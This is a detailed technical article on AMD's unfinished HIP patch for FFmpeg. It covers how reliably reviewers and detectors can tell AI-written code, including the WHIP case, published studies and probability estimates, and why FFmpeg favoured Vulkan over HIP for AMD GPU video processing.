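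Some repetition is useful, because reviewers need to know how to test a patch and users shouldn't have to search old commit messages to learn how to build FFmpeg. AMD's developer defended "those steps" as necessary, and one set of them probably was. But FFmpeg would have had to keep two documents up to date, and a third copy in its commit history would have been hard to correct. The copies already differed on the first day, in both the required option and the tools to install.

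The repetition also made the patch look more thorough than it was. The text file has a heading for verification, but the check below it only searches FFmpeg's list of build options for `--enable-hip`. This confirms that the user chose the option and the configure script accepted it, but doesn't test whether the GPU can run anything. The patch also contained no filter for the GPU to run.

### How much checking the patch had received

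AMD's developer may well have followed all five build steps and compiled FFmpeg without seeing any of the errors above. The build leaves out the loader, skips the compression rules and does not compile a useful GPU kernel. The faulty lines of help text appear only when a user asks for help. FFmpeg's automatic tests would have missed most of these errors for the same reasons.

The patch may have passed a build test, but there is fairly strong evidence that it did not get the "thorough manual review" that Zhao asked for. A reviewer without an AMD GPU could have noticed that two documents give different commands, or that the default chip is a Vega card when the requirements begin with RDNA2. Compiling one small file that included the 307-line loader would have exposed the mismatched names. The developer probably tested the part that FFmpeg would use immediately and gave much less attention to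 the rest.

Sending unfinished groundwork is a sensible way to begin a large piece of work, because reviewers can comment on the general approach before anyone spends weeks on filters. But the patch's description did not call it a draft, and the documentation gave users detailed instructions for a feature that did nothing yet. If AMD's developer mainly wanted to know whether FFmpeg would accept HIP at all, a short message and a much smaller patch would have been enough.

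We can't tell from these errors who or what wrote the code. People have always made such mistakes, especially when copying working code and adapting it to a new purpose. A programmer who renamed 24 types by hand could easily forget the macro that depends on them. A person who knew CUDA better than HIP might also confuse PTX with AMD's final machine code, as apparently happened here.

Similar faults appear in released software. GStreamer's change for compiling HIP code in advance has "kerenl" in its title and "architectur" in the description of an option. FFmpeg's developers have removed branches that could never run from one of their own decoders, deleted unused code elsewhere and added a missing dependency to the configure script. The file-copying tool that Apple shipped with macOS 15.2 listed an option in its help text but rejected it as unknown, so an FFmpeg developer had to change FFmpeg's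 configure script to work around the error.

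## Whether reviewers can tell that AI wrote code

FFmpeg's developers had thought they recognised AI-written code before AMD's patch. In July 2025 one of them noticed odd characters in encryption code that the project had already accepted. The student who had worked on it replied within hours and confirmed part of the suspicion. Nobody has confirmed the suspicion about AMD's patch, so the earlier case is a useful check on the signs reviewers rely on.

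### The WHIP case

WHIP (WebRTC-HTTP Ingestion Protocol) is a standard for sending live video to a server with very little delay, and it requires encryption. FFmpeg accepted its first WHIP code in June 2025, and Slashdot's *WHIP Muxer Merged To FFmpeg For Sub-Second Latency Streaming* puts it at nearly 3,000 lines. A student in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects, then reorganised the encryption part to fit it into FFmpeg's existing code for TLS, the system that also protects web pages.

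On 29 July, Kunhya (2025), in *[IMPORTANT] AI written TLS Code in WHIP patch*, told FFmpeg's mailing list that there was "strong evidence" that AI had written TLS code in the WHIP patch. He wanted the project to remove the code before its next release, and complained that the patch had been merged without review on the list.

Part of the evidence that AI wrote the code was a character in its comments that looks like a hyphen but is not the one on a keyboard. James Almer (2025), answering in the same thread, thought unusual language settings on the author's computer were a more likely explanation. Other developers had pointed out that the code seemed to serve one narrow purpose, as if somebody had written it from a prompt. Almer replied that people also write code this way, and that FFmpeg had often had to replace functions written for a single use.

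Kacper Michajlow (2025), who had pointed out the characters, disagreed. Michajlow had tried many LLMs and knew that they tended to insert such characters, whereas a programmer would type an ordinary hyphen whatever the settings, because C code is full of them. A curly apostrophe also appeared a few lines down. Michajlow could delete the comments, ask a leading LLM to write new ones and get the same apostrophe back.

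Michajlow considered the comments another strong sign because nearly every operation had one. For instance, a call to `memcpy` had the comment "Copy data & NUL-terminate", although C programmers know that this standard function copies data. An LLM would also reproduce that. Almer had not known about the characters and accepted the point, but he already knew that LLMs comment too much.

Less than five hours after Kunhya's message, the student admitted using AI for the functions that convert keys and certificates to and from PEM, a text format. The student had thought these functions simple enough to write without consulting the internet standards, and had tested them before submitting them. The student said the rest was handwritten, including everything that had to follow those standards, apologised, and promised to avoid AI-generated code in future.

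Michajlow had singled out the function `pkey_to_pem_string`, which does this kind of conversion, so the signs led to the right code, but they supported a much weaker conclusion about the TLS code as a whole. Michajlow's experiment showed that LLMs write this way, but not how rarely people do. Some word processors insert curly apostrophes automatically, for example. We also can't tell from one admission how often such suspicions are wrong, because a contributor who wrote everything by hand has no equally convincing way to prove it.

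The student thanked two mentors, one named Zhao. This was probably the same Zhao who reviewed AMD's patch. If so, the reviewer had seen a similar suspicion partly confirmed six months earlier.

FFmpeg's developers disagreed about what to do with the code. Almer wanted to take it out of the 8.0 release and review it properly in the development version. Michajlow asked only for a good review and did not object to AI if somebody "heavily sanitized" its output. Timo Rothenpieler (2025) doubted that removal was realistic, because developers had already added at least two large sets of changes on top of the original. Niklas Haas (2025), giving a personal view rather than the Technical Committee's, thought removal was unnecessary because FFmpeg had marked the code experimental and other developers had since cleaned it up. LWN (2025) reported that FFmpeg 8.0 came out in August with WHIP on its list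 of new formats, so the project evidently kept the feature.

Nicolas George (2025) wanted the code removed immediately. Some of George's complaints were unrelated to AI, such as that one commit mixed several independent changes and did not follow FFmpeg's style. But George also argued that AI's bugs "are different from bugs introduced by humans" and that reviewers lack the training to spot them efficiently.

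Research partly supports the first half of that argument. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison, describes AI code as simpler but more repetitive, with frequent unused code, leftover debugging and more of the most serious security flaws. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences in code that developers had put to use. An automatic checker gave mostly the same kinds of warnings for both, and fewer for AI code overall (10.0 per thousand lines, against 13.6 for human code). But in C, FFmpeg's main language, AI code drew more warnings. Both studies compared the code itself, so they don't show whether reviewers are worse at catching AI's mistakes.

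### How often people guess right

Programmers elsewhere look for much the same signs. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts collected from Reddit and Hacker News in September 2025. The posters mentioned emojis in comments, step-by-step commenting, wordiness and stray Unicode characters. One claimed that five minutes was enough to recognise AI's work in a pull request of one or two thousand lines, while another suspected AI but wrote, "I just can't prove it". The posts show how confident programmers are, but nobody checked how often they were right.

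Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested whether developers could tell the difference, though with models that are now long out of date. In April 2023 they collected 44 responses from developers with three to five years' experience. Each developer saw 20 short Python or Java functions, half of them written by ChatGPT, and judged whether each was ChatGPT's or a human's. The average score was about 50%, no better than chance. The developers mistook 59% of ChatGPT's functions for human work and 42% of the human functions for ChatGPT's.

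The researchers had removed all the comments from the code. Zhao and Michajlow both relied partly on comments, so in that respect the test was harder than a real review. The functions were also very short, and the developers didn't know who had written them.

University markers did far better in *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (2024). Three of them judged 300 pieces of coursework and were right 85% of the time on average, ranging from 77% to 90%, but 8% of the work they called "Definitely AI" was written by humans. Markers see many answers to the same exercise and learn what students' work looks like, whereas an FFmpeg reviewer usually sees one patch for a given feature, from someone who might have ten years' experience.

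In ordinary review, reviewers who guess whether AI wrote the code may never find out if they were right. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced, and infer it from the description, the tests, the commit history and the author's replies. With so little feedback, a reviewer who is often wrong could stay confident for years.

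A wrong guess can harm the contributor. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the same survey of 239 practitioners, found that 65% had less initial trust in a pull request they took to be AI-written. When doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block such a request, compared with 19% for one they thought a human wrote. Reviewers may overstate their reaction, though. The paper also cites an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a change as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

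### How well detectors do

Software that detects AI-written prose tends to do badly on code. According to *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), seven such detectors had serious difficulty with code because grammar and meaning work differently there than in prose. In the study by Xu, Ni and colleagues, two commercial detectors were right about 54% of the time on Python functions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own detector, trained on similar functions, reached 99%.

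Results like that 99% are not a reliable guide to real reviews. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, collected over a million code samples from people and 43 models, and found that existing detectors did poorly on programming languages and kinds of software outside their training data. Most also missed AI-generated code when the model had simply been asked to write more like a person, although some extra training on such code largely fixed this.

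The most informative test for a project like FFmpeg is in Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, because they counted a file as AI-involved even if AI had written only part of it. Their detector starts from a small language model for code. They trained one copy further on AI-written files and another on human-written files. For each token (a word or symbol, roughly), the detector compares how likely the two copies think it is, given the code before it:

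```text
score = log P(token | AI copy) − log P(token | human copy)
```

A positive score means the token looks more typical of AI. The simplest version of the detector averages the scores over the file. More complex versions first evaluate each block of 8 or 16 lines, which helps when AI wrote only one section.

The researchers tested it on 11,773 AI-involved files and 2,541 human ones, setting the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human files. At that setting, the best versions caught 48.4% of the AI-involved files on average, and the best competing detector caught 36.1%. Results depended heavily on how much human code was left in the file. The scores below are for the version with eight-line blocks and combine performance on AI-involved and human files. A detector that called every file human would score between 33 and 40.

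| What the AI did | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a description | 86.3 |
| The same, using models absent from the detector's training | 90.7 |
| Rewrote a whole file after seeing the original | 83.3 |
| Made many short edits to a human file | 62.9 |
| Finished a file that a person had begun | 60.8 |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 50.4 |

The last three rows probably resemble everyday AI use more closely, and Xu, Liu and colleagues call their numbers an upper bound. On a separate collection of code that people and AI had written together, the best version caught 19.1% at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Half the AI passages in that collection were at most two lines long.

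False alarms were rare when the detector classified whole files. The researchers ran it on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, almost none of which AI could have written, and it flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. For some programming languages, the rate was about ten times the overall figure. For individual lines, it was 17%, so a reviewer who used the detector to highlight suspicious lines would see many highlighted in a human-written file.

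The detector relied on comments as much as Michajlow did. When the researchers ignored comments, the simplest version's catch rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Someone who deletes the comments from AI-written code before submitting it therefore removes much of the evidence, even if they never read the code itself.

### Whether AI code has more comments or is longer

Zhao's view that AI code is wordy is probably right about comments. Mao and colleagues compared 7,471 likely AI-written files with older human files from the same projects, and also compared a larger set of functions. The AI files had a higher proportion of comments, which was one of the clearer differences among 77 measures, most of which differed very little.

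However, they found the AI code by searching for comments in which developers credited a tool such as ChatGPT, so every AI file came from someone who had left at least one comment. This could have exaggerated the difference. The detector's reliance on comments is independent evidence that AI's comments are distinctive, though the comments could differ in wording as well as number.

There is less evidence that the code itself is longer. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of lines, but they had deliberately matched files of similar length, so their study can't settle the question. They also found that commits with AI code changed fewer files and lines than human ones. In the older functions that Xu, Ni and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's were shorter. Its Python functions averaged about 8 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, compared with 14 for people's.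 ChatGPT had worked from a brief description and sometimes left a gap for the programmer to fill in.

Length alone therefore doesn't make a 745-line patch suspicious. A high proportion of comments is better evidence that AI wrote it, but many people also comment heavily.

### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose that a reviewer flags a patch as AI-assisted. The chance that this is correct depends on three things: the share of all patches that used AI, the reviewer's hit rate (how many of those the reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (how many of the others the reviewer flags by mistake). Bayes' rule combines them:

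```text
P(AI | flag) = share × hit rate
               ÷ [share × hit rate + (1 − share) × false-alarm rate]
```

If 200 out of 1,000 patches used AI, a fairly good reviewer might flag 120 of them (60%), along with 80 of the other 800 (10%). The reviewer would then be wrongly suspecting the contributors of 80 of the 200 flagged patches, or 40%.

Nobody knows the true share for FFmpeg. Coding tools sometimes leave traces, such as a line in the commit message naming the tool. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that about 17% of work had such traces in the second quarter of 2026. That is a minimum, because a programmer who pastes in a chatbot's answer leaves no trace. The figure also covers a period after AMD's patch, and other projects may differ from FFmpeg. The table shows how much the assumed share matters. The first two rows use invented rates,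 and the others use rates from the studies above.

| Who or what flags the patch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | If 5% used AI | If 20% did | If 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good reviewer | 60% | 10% | 24% | 60% | 86% |
| The same reviewer, more suspicious of people | 60% | 20% | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| Developers in the 2023 test | 41% | 42% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Best detector, researchers' own test | 48.4% | 1% | 72% | 92% | 98% |
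| Best detector, code by people and AI together | 19.1% | 1% | 50% | 83% | 95% |

The developers in the 2023 test flagged human and AI code about equally often, so a flag from them barely changed the probability that AI wrote the code. A flag from the detector is much stronger evidence, even though the detector misses more than half the AI files, because it rarely flags human ones. When few patches use AI, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate makes a flag much less reliable.

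Heavy commenting, long instructions and general wordiness often come from a single habit, so counting them as three separate signs of AI use overstates the evidence. If each sign were three times as common in AI-assisted patches as in others, a reviewer who treated them as independent would raise the odds of AI use 27-fold. A thorough human writer would then seem almost certain to have used AI.

The calculation also covers only whether a developer used AI at all, which is a much weaker claim than that AI wrote the patch or that nobody checked it. The signs probably work best on people who submit AI's output without tidying it. A careful developer would remove the strange characters and needless comments, and reviewers might never suspect anything. If 20% of patches involved AI, the fairly good reviewer above would leave 800 patches unflagged, and 80 of those would have used AI.

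### The signs in AMD's patch

The needless comments and wordiness that Zhao criticised are easy to find in pull request #21595. In the loader, labels such as "Core functions", "Memory management" and "Error handling" divide up functions whose names already make the categories fairly clear. The comment "HIP memory copy types" sits above a list called `hipMemcpyKind`. The first note at the end of the description repeats the opening paragraph's explanation that HIP lets code run on AMD GPUs.

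The patch mostly lacks the stronger signs from the WHIP case. Its description and two header files contain only ordinary keyboard characters. The developer did not comment on every operation, and the function that loads AMD's library runs for about 40 lines without a comment. The commit message has no line crediting an AI tool, although many ways of using AI would not have added one.

The comments and instructions have good innocent explanations. Companies often want installation guides with numbered steps, a list of required software and notes at the end, and AMD's developer may have written one out of habit. The developer also modelled one header on FFmpeg's CUDA header, which could explain its layout and some of its labels. The loader's list of more than 70 error codes looks excessive for a patch without a filter, but an AMD employee could have copied it from the company's own files.

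Language is harder to interpret. The patch is in fluent, rather formal English, while the developer's reply to Zhao is not. Someone writing in a second language might have used an LLM to polish the text but not to write any code, which would explain both the fluency and the wordiness. The developer could equally have adapted AMD's existing documentation, asked a colleague for help, or taken more care over the patch than over the reply. A second-language writer may also explain more than necessary for fear of being misunderstood.

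The patch's faults are weak evidence of whether AI wrote it. The patch contains settings with no effect, and *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* associates unused code with AI. But in the real projects that Mao and colleagues studied, the two most common warnings, both about unused or ineffective code, made up 51% of all warnings for human code and 45% for AI code.

A generous assumption is that the comments and wordiness are three times as common in AI-assisted patches as in others. If 20% of comparable developers used AI for such work in January 2026, the probability that this patch was AI-assisted would rise from 20% to 43%. If 50% did, it would rise from 50% to 75%. AI had become common enough in programming by then that 50% seems more realistic, so the developer probably had some help from AI. That conclusion is based mostly on how common AI was and much less on the patch itself. It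 also leaves open whether AI wrote the code, the instructions or a few sentences of the description.

Running a detector on the patch would not establish whether AI wrote it. Detectors are less reliable on files adapted from existing human code, as this one was, so a negative result would mean little. A positive result would raise the probability that AI was used, but would not show which parts it wrote. Asking an LLM to write a HIP loader and comparing it with AMD's, as Michajlow did, would now have the further problem that newer models may have been trained on AMD's patch.

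The developer's account would be better evidence, especially if the developer identified which parts AI had written, as the student did. Saved chatbot conversations, the logs of AMD's coding tools or earlier drafts of the files could support or contradict that account. A simple denial would be harder to assess, since FFmpeg's post would have given the developer a reason to deny using AI.

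## Why FFmpeg preferred Vulkan to AMD's HIP

FFmpeg could refuse AMD's patch on technical grounds, regardless of who or what had written it. Commenters objected that Vulkan already covered AMD's GPUs, but PCGamesN gives this objection one sentence and quotes none of them. An FFmpeg developer and an AMD contributor had argued over a very similar question in 2024, and both gave their reasons in public.

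The objection was correct but incomplete. AMD's developer said the patch was for "enabling GPU-accelerated video processing on AMD GPUs", and FFmpeg already had at least four ways to do that. Whether HIP would have added anything depends on what those existing methods could do.

### The routes FFmpeg already had

A GPU has fixed video circuits that decode and encode certain formats, such as H.264, HEVC and AV1, and can do little else. It also has general processors that run whatever program a developer writes for them, such as one that resizes pictures. The fixed circuits are fast and leave the computer's main processor free, but according to FFmpeg's wiki, their encoders need more data than a good software encoder to reach the same quality.

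AMF, AMD's own system, uses the fixed circuits for decoding and encoding, and also offers filters that run on the general processors. FFmpeg's *vpp amf* describes one that resizes pictures and converts colours. Another, added in FFmpeg 8.0, enlarges pictures with more advanced methods. AMF is mainly useful on Windows. A table in FFmpeg's wiki, about two years old, marks it as impossible on Linux. A contributor to the mailing list of the video editor Cinelerra-GG (2024) found that AMF seemed to need AMD's proprietary driver software on Linux, and suspected that it used Vulkan anyway.

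Microsoft's Direct3D 12 works only on Windows but supports GPUs from several manufacturers. The developer who sent the HIP patch was already writing Direct3D 12 code for FFmpeg, including a filter that measures how parts of the picture move between frames. The filter is dated 26 January 2026 in FFmpeg's commit history, about seven hours before the developer finished the HIP patch.

On Linux, VAAPI gives programs access to the fixed circuits. Intel originally developed it, and AMD's cards support it through Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers. The wiki lists AMD's support as partial.

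Vulkan works on both Windows and Linux, with GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The part called Vulkan Video controls the fixed circuits. Cerveau, a developer at the software company Igalia, says the group behind Vulkan Video started in March 2018 and that AMD was one of the companies leading it, so AMD helped create the alternative that FFmpeg's commenters preferred. Vulkan can also run compute shaders, its equivalent of HIP's GPU kernels, on the general processors. FFmpeg uses these shaders for filters and for some whole video formats that the fixed circuits don't support, according to *Video Encoding and Decoding with Vulkan Compute Shaders in FFmpeg* by Khronos Group, which publishes the Vulkan standard.

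| Route | Systems | Use of the fixed video circuits | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | Windows, and apparently Linux with AMD's proprietary software | Decoding and encoding | Resizing, colour conversion and enlarging, on the general processors |
| Direct3D 12 | Windows | Decoding, encoding and measuring motion | Deinterlacing since March 2026, on hardware the driver chooses |
| VAAPI | Linux | Decoding and encoding | Resizing and deinterlacing, on hardware the driver chooses |
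| Vulkan | Windows and Linux | Decoding and encoding | Resizing and many others, on the general processors |
| HIP, in AMD's patch | Windows | None | None yet; later ones would use the general processors |

HIP has no functions for the video circuits, so even a finished version of AMD's work would have needed one of the other four routes to decode a video and encode the result.

### Resizing one frame

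Suppose that somebody with a recent AMD card on Windows wants to turn a 4K video into a smaller 1080p one. With Vulkan, the command would look roughly like this:

```sh
ffmpeg -init_hw_device vulkan=amd:0 -hwaccel vulkan \
  -hwaccel_output_format vulkan -i input.mp4 \
  -vf scale_vulkan=w=1920:h=1080 -c:v hevc_vulkan output.mp4
```

FFmpeg sends the compressed data to the card, where the fixed circuits decode it and leave the frame in the card's memory as a Vulkan image. The filter `scale_vulkan` starts a compute shader that reads this image and writes a smaller one. The encoder `hevc_vulkan` passes the smaller image to the fixed circuits, and only the compressed result returns to main memory. The filter was already in version 4.3.1, from 2020, with two resizing methods (FFmpeg's *vf scale vulkan*).

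A HIP version would start with another system, for example Direct3D 12. The decoded frame would then be in memory that belongs to Direct3D 12, and a HIP GPU kernel could not simply read it. FFmpeg could get around this by copying:

1. Direct3D 12 decodes the 4K frame, and FFmpeg copies it from the card to main memory.
2. FFmpeg copies it back to the card, into memory that belongs to HIP.
3. The HIP GPU kernel resizes it, and FFmpeg copies the smaller frame to main memory.
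4. FFmpeg copies the smaller frame to the card again, and the encoder compresses it.

In the most common format, each pixel takes one and a half bytes. The amount of copying is easy to work out:

```text
4K frame:        3840 × 2160 × 1.5 bytes = 12.4 MB
1080p frame:     1920 × 1080 × 1.5 bytes =  3.1 MB
four copies:     2 × 12.4 + 2 × 3.1      = 31 MB per frame
at 60 frames/s:  31 × 60                 ≈ 1.9 GB per second
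```

A modern graphics card's connection can carry around 30 GB per second in each direction, so the amount of data is tolerable. The delays are probably a bigger problem, because the card may have to wait for each copy and the main processor has to manage the copying. For AMD cards, FFmpeg's wiki says keeping frames on the card between decoding and encoding will improve speed "greatly", though it gives no measurements.

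The better solution is for both systems to share memory. Direct3D 12 would export a reference to the frame, and HIP would import it. The two would also need a signal so that HIP did not start reading before the decoder had finished. A commenter on Hacker News says that much of this work is specific to each platform because Windows, macOS and Linux all represent shared pictures differently, and that the program has to reverse the conversion to get the frame back.

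HIP has functions for importing memory, but the loader in pull request #21595 omits them. It does include `hipMemcpy` and `hipMemcpyAsync`, which copy data. The developer of the first HIP filter would have had to either extend the loader or have the filter copy every frame twice in each direction.

Vulkan has some of the same trouble when combined with another system. In *libplacebo in 7.1.1 and vaapi decode/encode on rx550* (Randrianasulu, 2025), a user with an old Radeon RX 550 could not get Vulkan to decode video, so he tried decoding with VAAPI and filtering with Vulkan. The next day he reported in *Ah, no vaapi-vulkan interop on gfx8!* (Randrianasulu, 2025) that sharing frames between the two needed a Vulkan extension that only Vega and newer AMD cards had. HIP would not have helped him either, because AMD's patch required RDNA2, which is newer than Vega.

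### The 2024 dispute over AMF

AMD had promoted Vulkan to FFmpeg's developers years earlier. In November 2017, an AMD employee who wanted FFmpeg to accept AMF encoding suggested that this would also help bring Vulkan into the project. Hoyos (2017) replied sceptically in *Added HW H.264 and HEVC encoding for AMD GPUs*: "Why did I so strongly expect this argument?" FFmpeg later added AMF encoders.

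In May 2024 AMD proposed a large extension that would let AMF's decoders, filters and encoders share frames without copying them to main memory. Dmitrii Ovchinnikov, who contributed the patches, promised a "significant performance uplift". The patches solved the copying problem that HIP would have had.

Lynne, who has written much of FFmpeg's Vulkan code, objected to adding the AMF code. Lynne (2024), in *[PATCH 01/10, v2] avutil* asked, "Is there a reason to add this code in now?" Lynne argued that Vulkan encoding would soon support every manufacturer's special optimisations. Lynne also said that few people used AMF on Linux, partly because many distributions didn't package it, and that Direct3D 12 was becoming more popular on Windows. AMD had already published its upscaling code, Lynne added, so FFmpeg didn't need AMF to get it.

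Four weeks later, Ovchinnikov (2024), in *[PATCH 01/10, v3] avutil*, answered with a list of things that AMF could do and that Vulkan and Direct3D 12 would not offer in the foreseeable future:

- encoding with very little delay
- analysing frames in advance, so that the encoder can decide where to spend data
- using the video circuits of a separate graphics card and of the main processor's built-in GPU together
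- faster memory access on chips that combine a main processor and a GPU
- an upscaler designed for video, where AMD's published one was for games

He added that AMD's specialised video cards could eventually work with FFmpeg through AMF, and that more filters were coming.

In a reply that Phoronix reprinted, Lynne asked, "Do you really not talk with each other over there?" Lynne called the patches "a lot of vendor-specific code" that overlapped with an existing standard, and asked why FFmpeg should accept and maintain them just as people were starting to use Vulkan for video.

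Lynne's "quite soon" was accurate. FFmpeg got Vulkan encoding in version 7.1, about four months after Ovchinnikov's answer, when developers completed the work that Lynne had listed in *Add support for Vulkan encoding* as important for the release. But AMD was also right that the standard was behind. According to Cerveau, Vulkan's extension for encoding AV1 came out only in November 2024, when FFmpeg could already encode AV1 through AMF.

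FFmpeg accepted the AMF code in early 2025. So overlapping with Vulkan was evidently not enough to exclude code for one manufacturer's chips, at least when the manufacturer could name specific things Vulkan lacked and had working code for them. The description of AMD's HIP patch, however, did not mention Vulkan or any task that HIP would do better, and the patch contained no filter to test or time.

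Lynne may also have been among the commenters who objected to HIP, but PCGamesN names none of them. Someone who has spent years on FFmpeg's Vulkan code has an obvious interest in other people using it, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though the comparison of the two routes above doesn't depend on who made it.

### AMD's best case

FFmpeg already had filters that worked only on Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD's developer named two of them, `scale_cuda` and `yadif_cuda`, as models for future HIP filters. If FFmpeg's developers thought Vulkan made single-manufacturer filters unnecessary, they could have applied the same reasoning to Nvidia. But they kept accepting Nvidia-only code after January 2026. Linuxiac's *FFmpeg 9.0 Released with Animated WebP Decoding and New Hardware Acceleration* reports a new CUDA filter for rotating frames. An AMD employee could easily see this as a double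 standard.

There is a technical reason for treating them differently. In FFmpeg, CUDA is also the link between Nvidia's decoder and encoder. This command, adapted from an example in FFmpeg's wiki, decodes, resizes and encodes without the frame leaving the card:

```sh
ffmpeg -hwaccel cuda -hwaccel_output_format cuda -i input.mkv \
  -vf scale_cuda=1280:-2 -c:v hevc_nvenc output.mkv
```

Nvidia's decoder produces CUDA frames, which the filter works on and the encoder accepts. AMD's decoders do not produce HIP frames, so the AMD counterpart is AMF, which FFmpeg already had.

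A better argument for HIP is that it would make existing CUDA code easy to reuse, because the two programming languages are nearly identical. GStreamer Conference's *AMD HIP + GSTREAMER* (2025) shows a small program that needs only a different header and a different prefix on one function to move from CUDA to HIP. FFmpeg's developers had already written and corrected a set of CUDA filters, and converting those filters' GPU kernels to HIP could have been much quicker than writing compute shaders. This would have been most valuable for filters with no Vulkan version, but FFmpeg had both CUDA and Vulkan filters for resizing, the most obvious first candidate.

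AMD could also point to GStreamer, the other open-source video toolkit, which accepted HIP in June 2025. Max Campbell of Veo and GStreamer developer Seungha Yang presented the work that October in *Bringing AMD HIP into GStreamer* (2025). Veo was moving its sports analysis and live streaming to software that could run on both Nvidia and AMD hardware. Campbell and Yang's main reason was therefore to support both manufacturers with the same code, which GStreamer's release notes also give as HIP's advantage. HIP runs directly on AMD's GPUs, while on Nvidia's it is a thin layer that passes each request to CUDA.

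AMD's development kit makes developers choose between AMD and Nvidia when they compile a program, so Yang had to write functions that take the manufacturer as an additional input and load either HIP or CUDA while the program is running. This lets one copy of GStreamer support both. The plugin can resize pictures, convert colours and combine several videos into one picture.

GStreamer's HIP support has the same basic limit that FFmpeg's would have had. The slides call HIP "compute-only" and list decoding and encoding support as the main missing feature. According to GStreamer's *hipscale*, the resizing component accepts frames only in HIP's own memory, so users need separate components to move frames in and out. For Nvidia, Yang had added direct copying between CUDA and HIP memory by June 2025. The equivalent for AMD, a link between HIP and Vulkan's decoders and encoders, was still listed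 as future work in October, which left GStreamer's HIP filters better connected to Nvidia's video circuits than to AMD's.

GStreamer also took less risk by accepting HIP. It consists largely of plugins, which distributors can package separately. The HIP plugin belongs to "GStreamer Bad Plug-ins", a collection for components that don't yet meet the project's full standards. FFmpeg has no equivalent collection, and its filters become part of a single library.

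AMD's patch supported only AMD's GPUs, so it lacked the support for both AMD and Nvidia that had attracted GStreamer's developers. A proposal to replace FFmpeg's CUDA filters with HIP ones that ran on both would have been much more interesting, but also riskier, because the CUDA filters already worked and Nvidia's users would have gained nothing.

GStreamer's example weakens the idea that a project has to choose between HIP and Vulkan. Version 1.28.0 of the toolkit came out on 27 January 2026, the day after AMD's developer finished the FFmpeg patch. Its release notes (GStreamer, 2026) list HIP first among the highlights, followed by several additions to Vulkan Video.

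### What another route would cost

In February 2026, a user asked on Libav-user (2026), an FFmpeg mailing list, whether filters could run on any GPU. The reply was that "every hardware API needs its own filters". FFmpeg has separate resizing filters for the main processor, CUDA, Vulkan and AMF, among others. Adding HIP would probably have meant another, and anyone who added an option or fixed a mistake in one version would have had to consider whether the others needed the same change.

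Two AMD filters from January 2026 needed this upkeep on a small scale. On 19 January FFmpeg accepted an AMF filter for recording the screen, and ten days later another developer removed an unused variable from it. On 27 January Zhao, who reviewed the HIP patch, tidied the motion filter that FFmpeg had just accepted from the same AMD developer. Zhao removed its named constants for the permitted block sizes, remarking that a constant named 8 with the value 8 is redundant. Neither fix can have taken long, but in both cases someone other than the filter's author made it.

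With Vulkan, this work benefits more users because one version of a filter can run on AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs. Vulkan's compute shaders reach the driver in an intermediate language called SPIR-V, which the driver translates for the computer's GPU. The HIP patch would have compiled code in advance for particular AMD chips.

However, Vulkan also takes work to maintain. The reply on Libav-user called it the most generic option but "still highly volatile in nature". That month, Lynne removed FFmpeg's code for one way of passing data to shaders because "driver support never caught on", and wrote of its replacement, "We'll see how it goes." On the same day, another developer repaired `scale_vulkan`, whose shader had stopped compiling for ordinary resizing after a change related to camera footage. The Vulkan command above would have failed on development versions with that bug.

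Even so, FFmpeg's developers were going to do this work whether or not they accepted HIP, so the choice was between Vulkan alone and Vulkan plus HIP. HIP had to offer something extra to be worth adding, and the patch as submitted didn't. I expect most projects with few maintainers would refuse it for that reason, however well its author had checked it.

### Vulkan, AMF and HIP since the refusal

FFmpeg has continued to extend its Vulkan code. Version 8.0, from August 2025, could already use compute shaders to encode and decode FFV1, a format that archives use to store video without loss. Version 9.0 added a filter for 360-degree video and Vulkan decoding of APV, Samsung's format for professional recording, in August 2026. Linuxiac's *FFmpeg 9.1 Released with Improved AAC Encoding, Vulkan Support* (2026) reports that version 9.1 added an APV encoder in November.

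The most relevant change for resizing came in version 9.0, when FFmpeg's developers extended their new system for scaling and colour conversion to Vulkan. Kempf explains that the system breaks each conversion into small operations, simplifies the list and then translates it for either the main processor or the GPU. Developers can ask for exact results, including from the Vulkan version. If this works well, FFmpeg's developers will need to write much less separate resizing code for GPUs. The new system still has to be turned on through a setting marked unstable, and the old code remains the default.

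Published speeds suggest that Vulkan can use AMD's general processors well. In July 2025 a contributor to the mailing list of Cinelerra-GG (2025) passed on these results from an FFmpeg developer's test of Vulkan decoding, using raw camera footage about 5,800 pixels wide:

| GPU | Frames per second |
|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 6900 XT | 63 |
| AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX | 84 |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 120 |
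| Intel (model not given) | 9 |

The faster AMD card reached 70% of the speed of the Nvidia card, a professional model that costs several times as much. Lynne (2025), in *[PATCH v3 5/5] lavc* quotes another test from the code's author, in which a Vulkan encoder for the VC-2 format processed a one-minute video in about 30 seconds on a cheap Nvidia card, compared with two and a half minutes on a laptop's main processor.

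Nobody has published a HIP result for FFmpeg, so these figures don't show that Vulkan is as fast as HIP. The difference would probably be small for a simple job such as resizing, because the GPU spends much of its time reading and writing pixels in either case. More complicated filters might benefit from AMD's own compiler and libraries, and a single measurement showing this would have strengthened the case for AMD's patch considerably.

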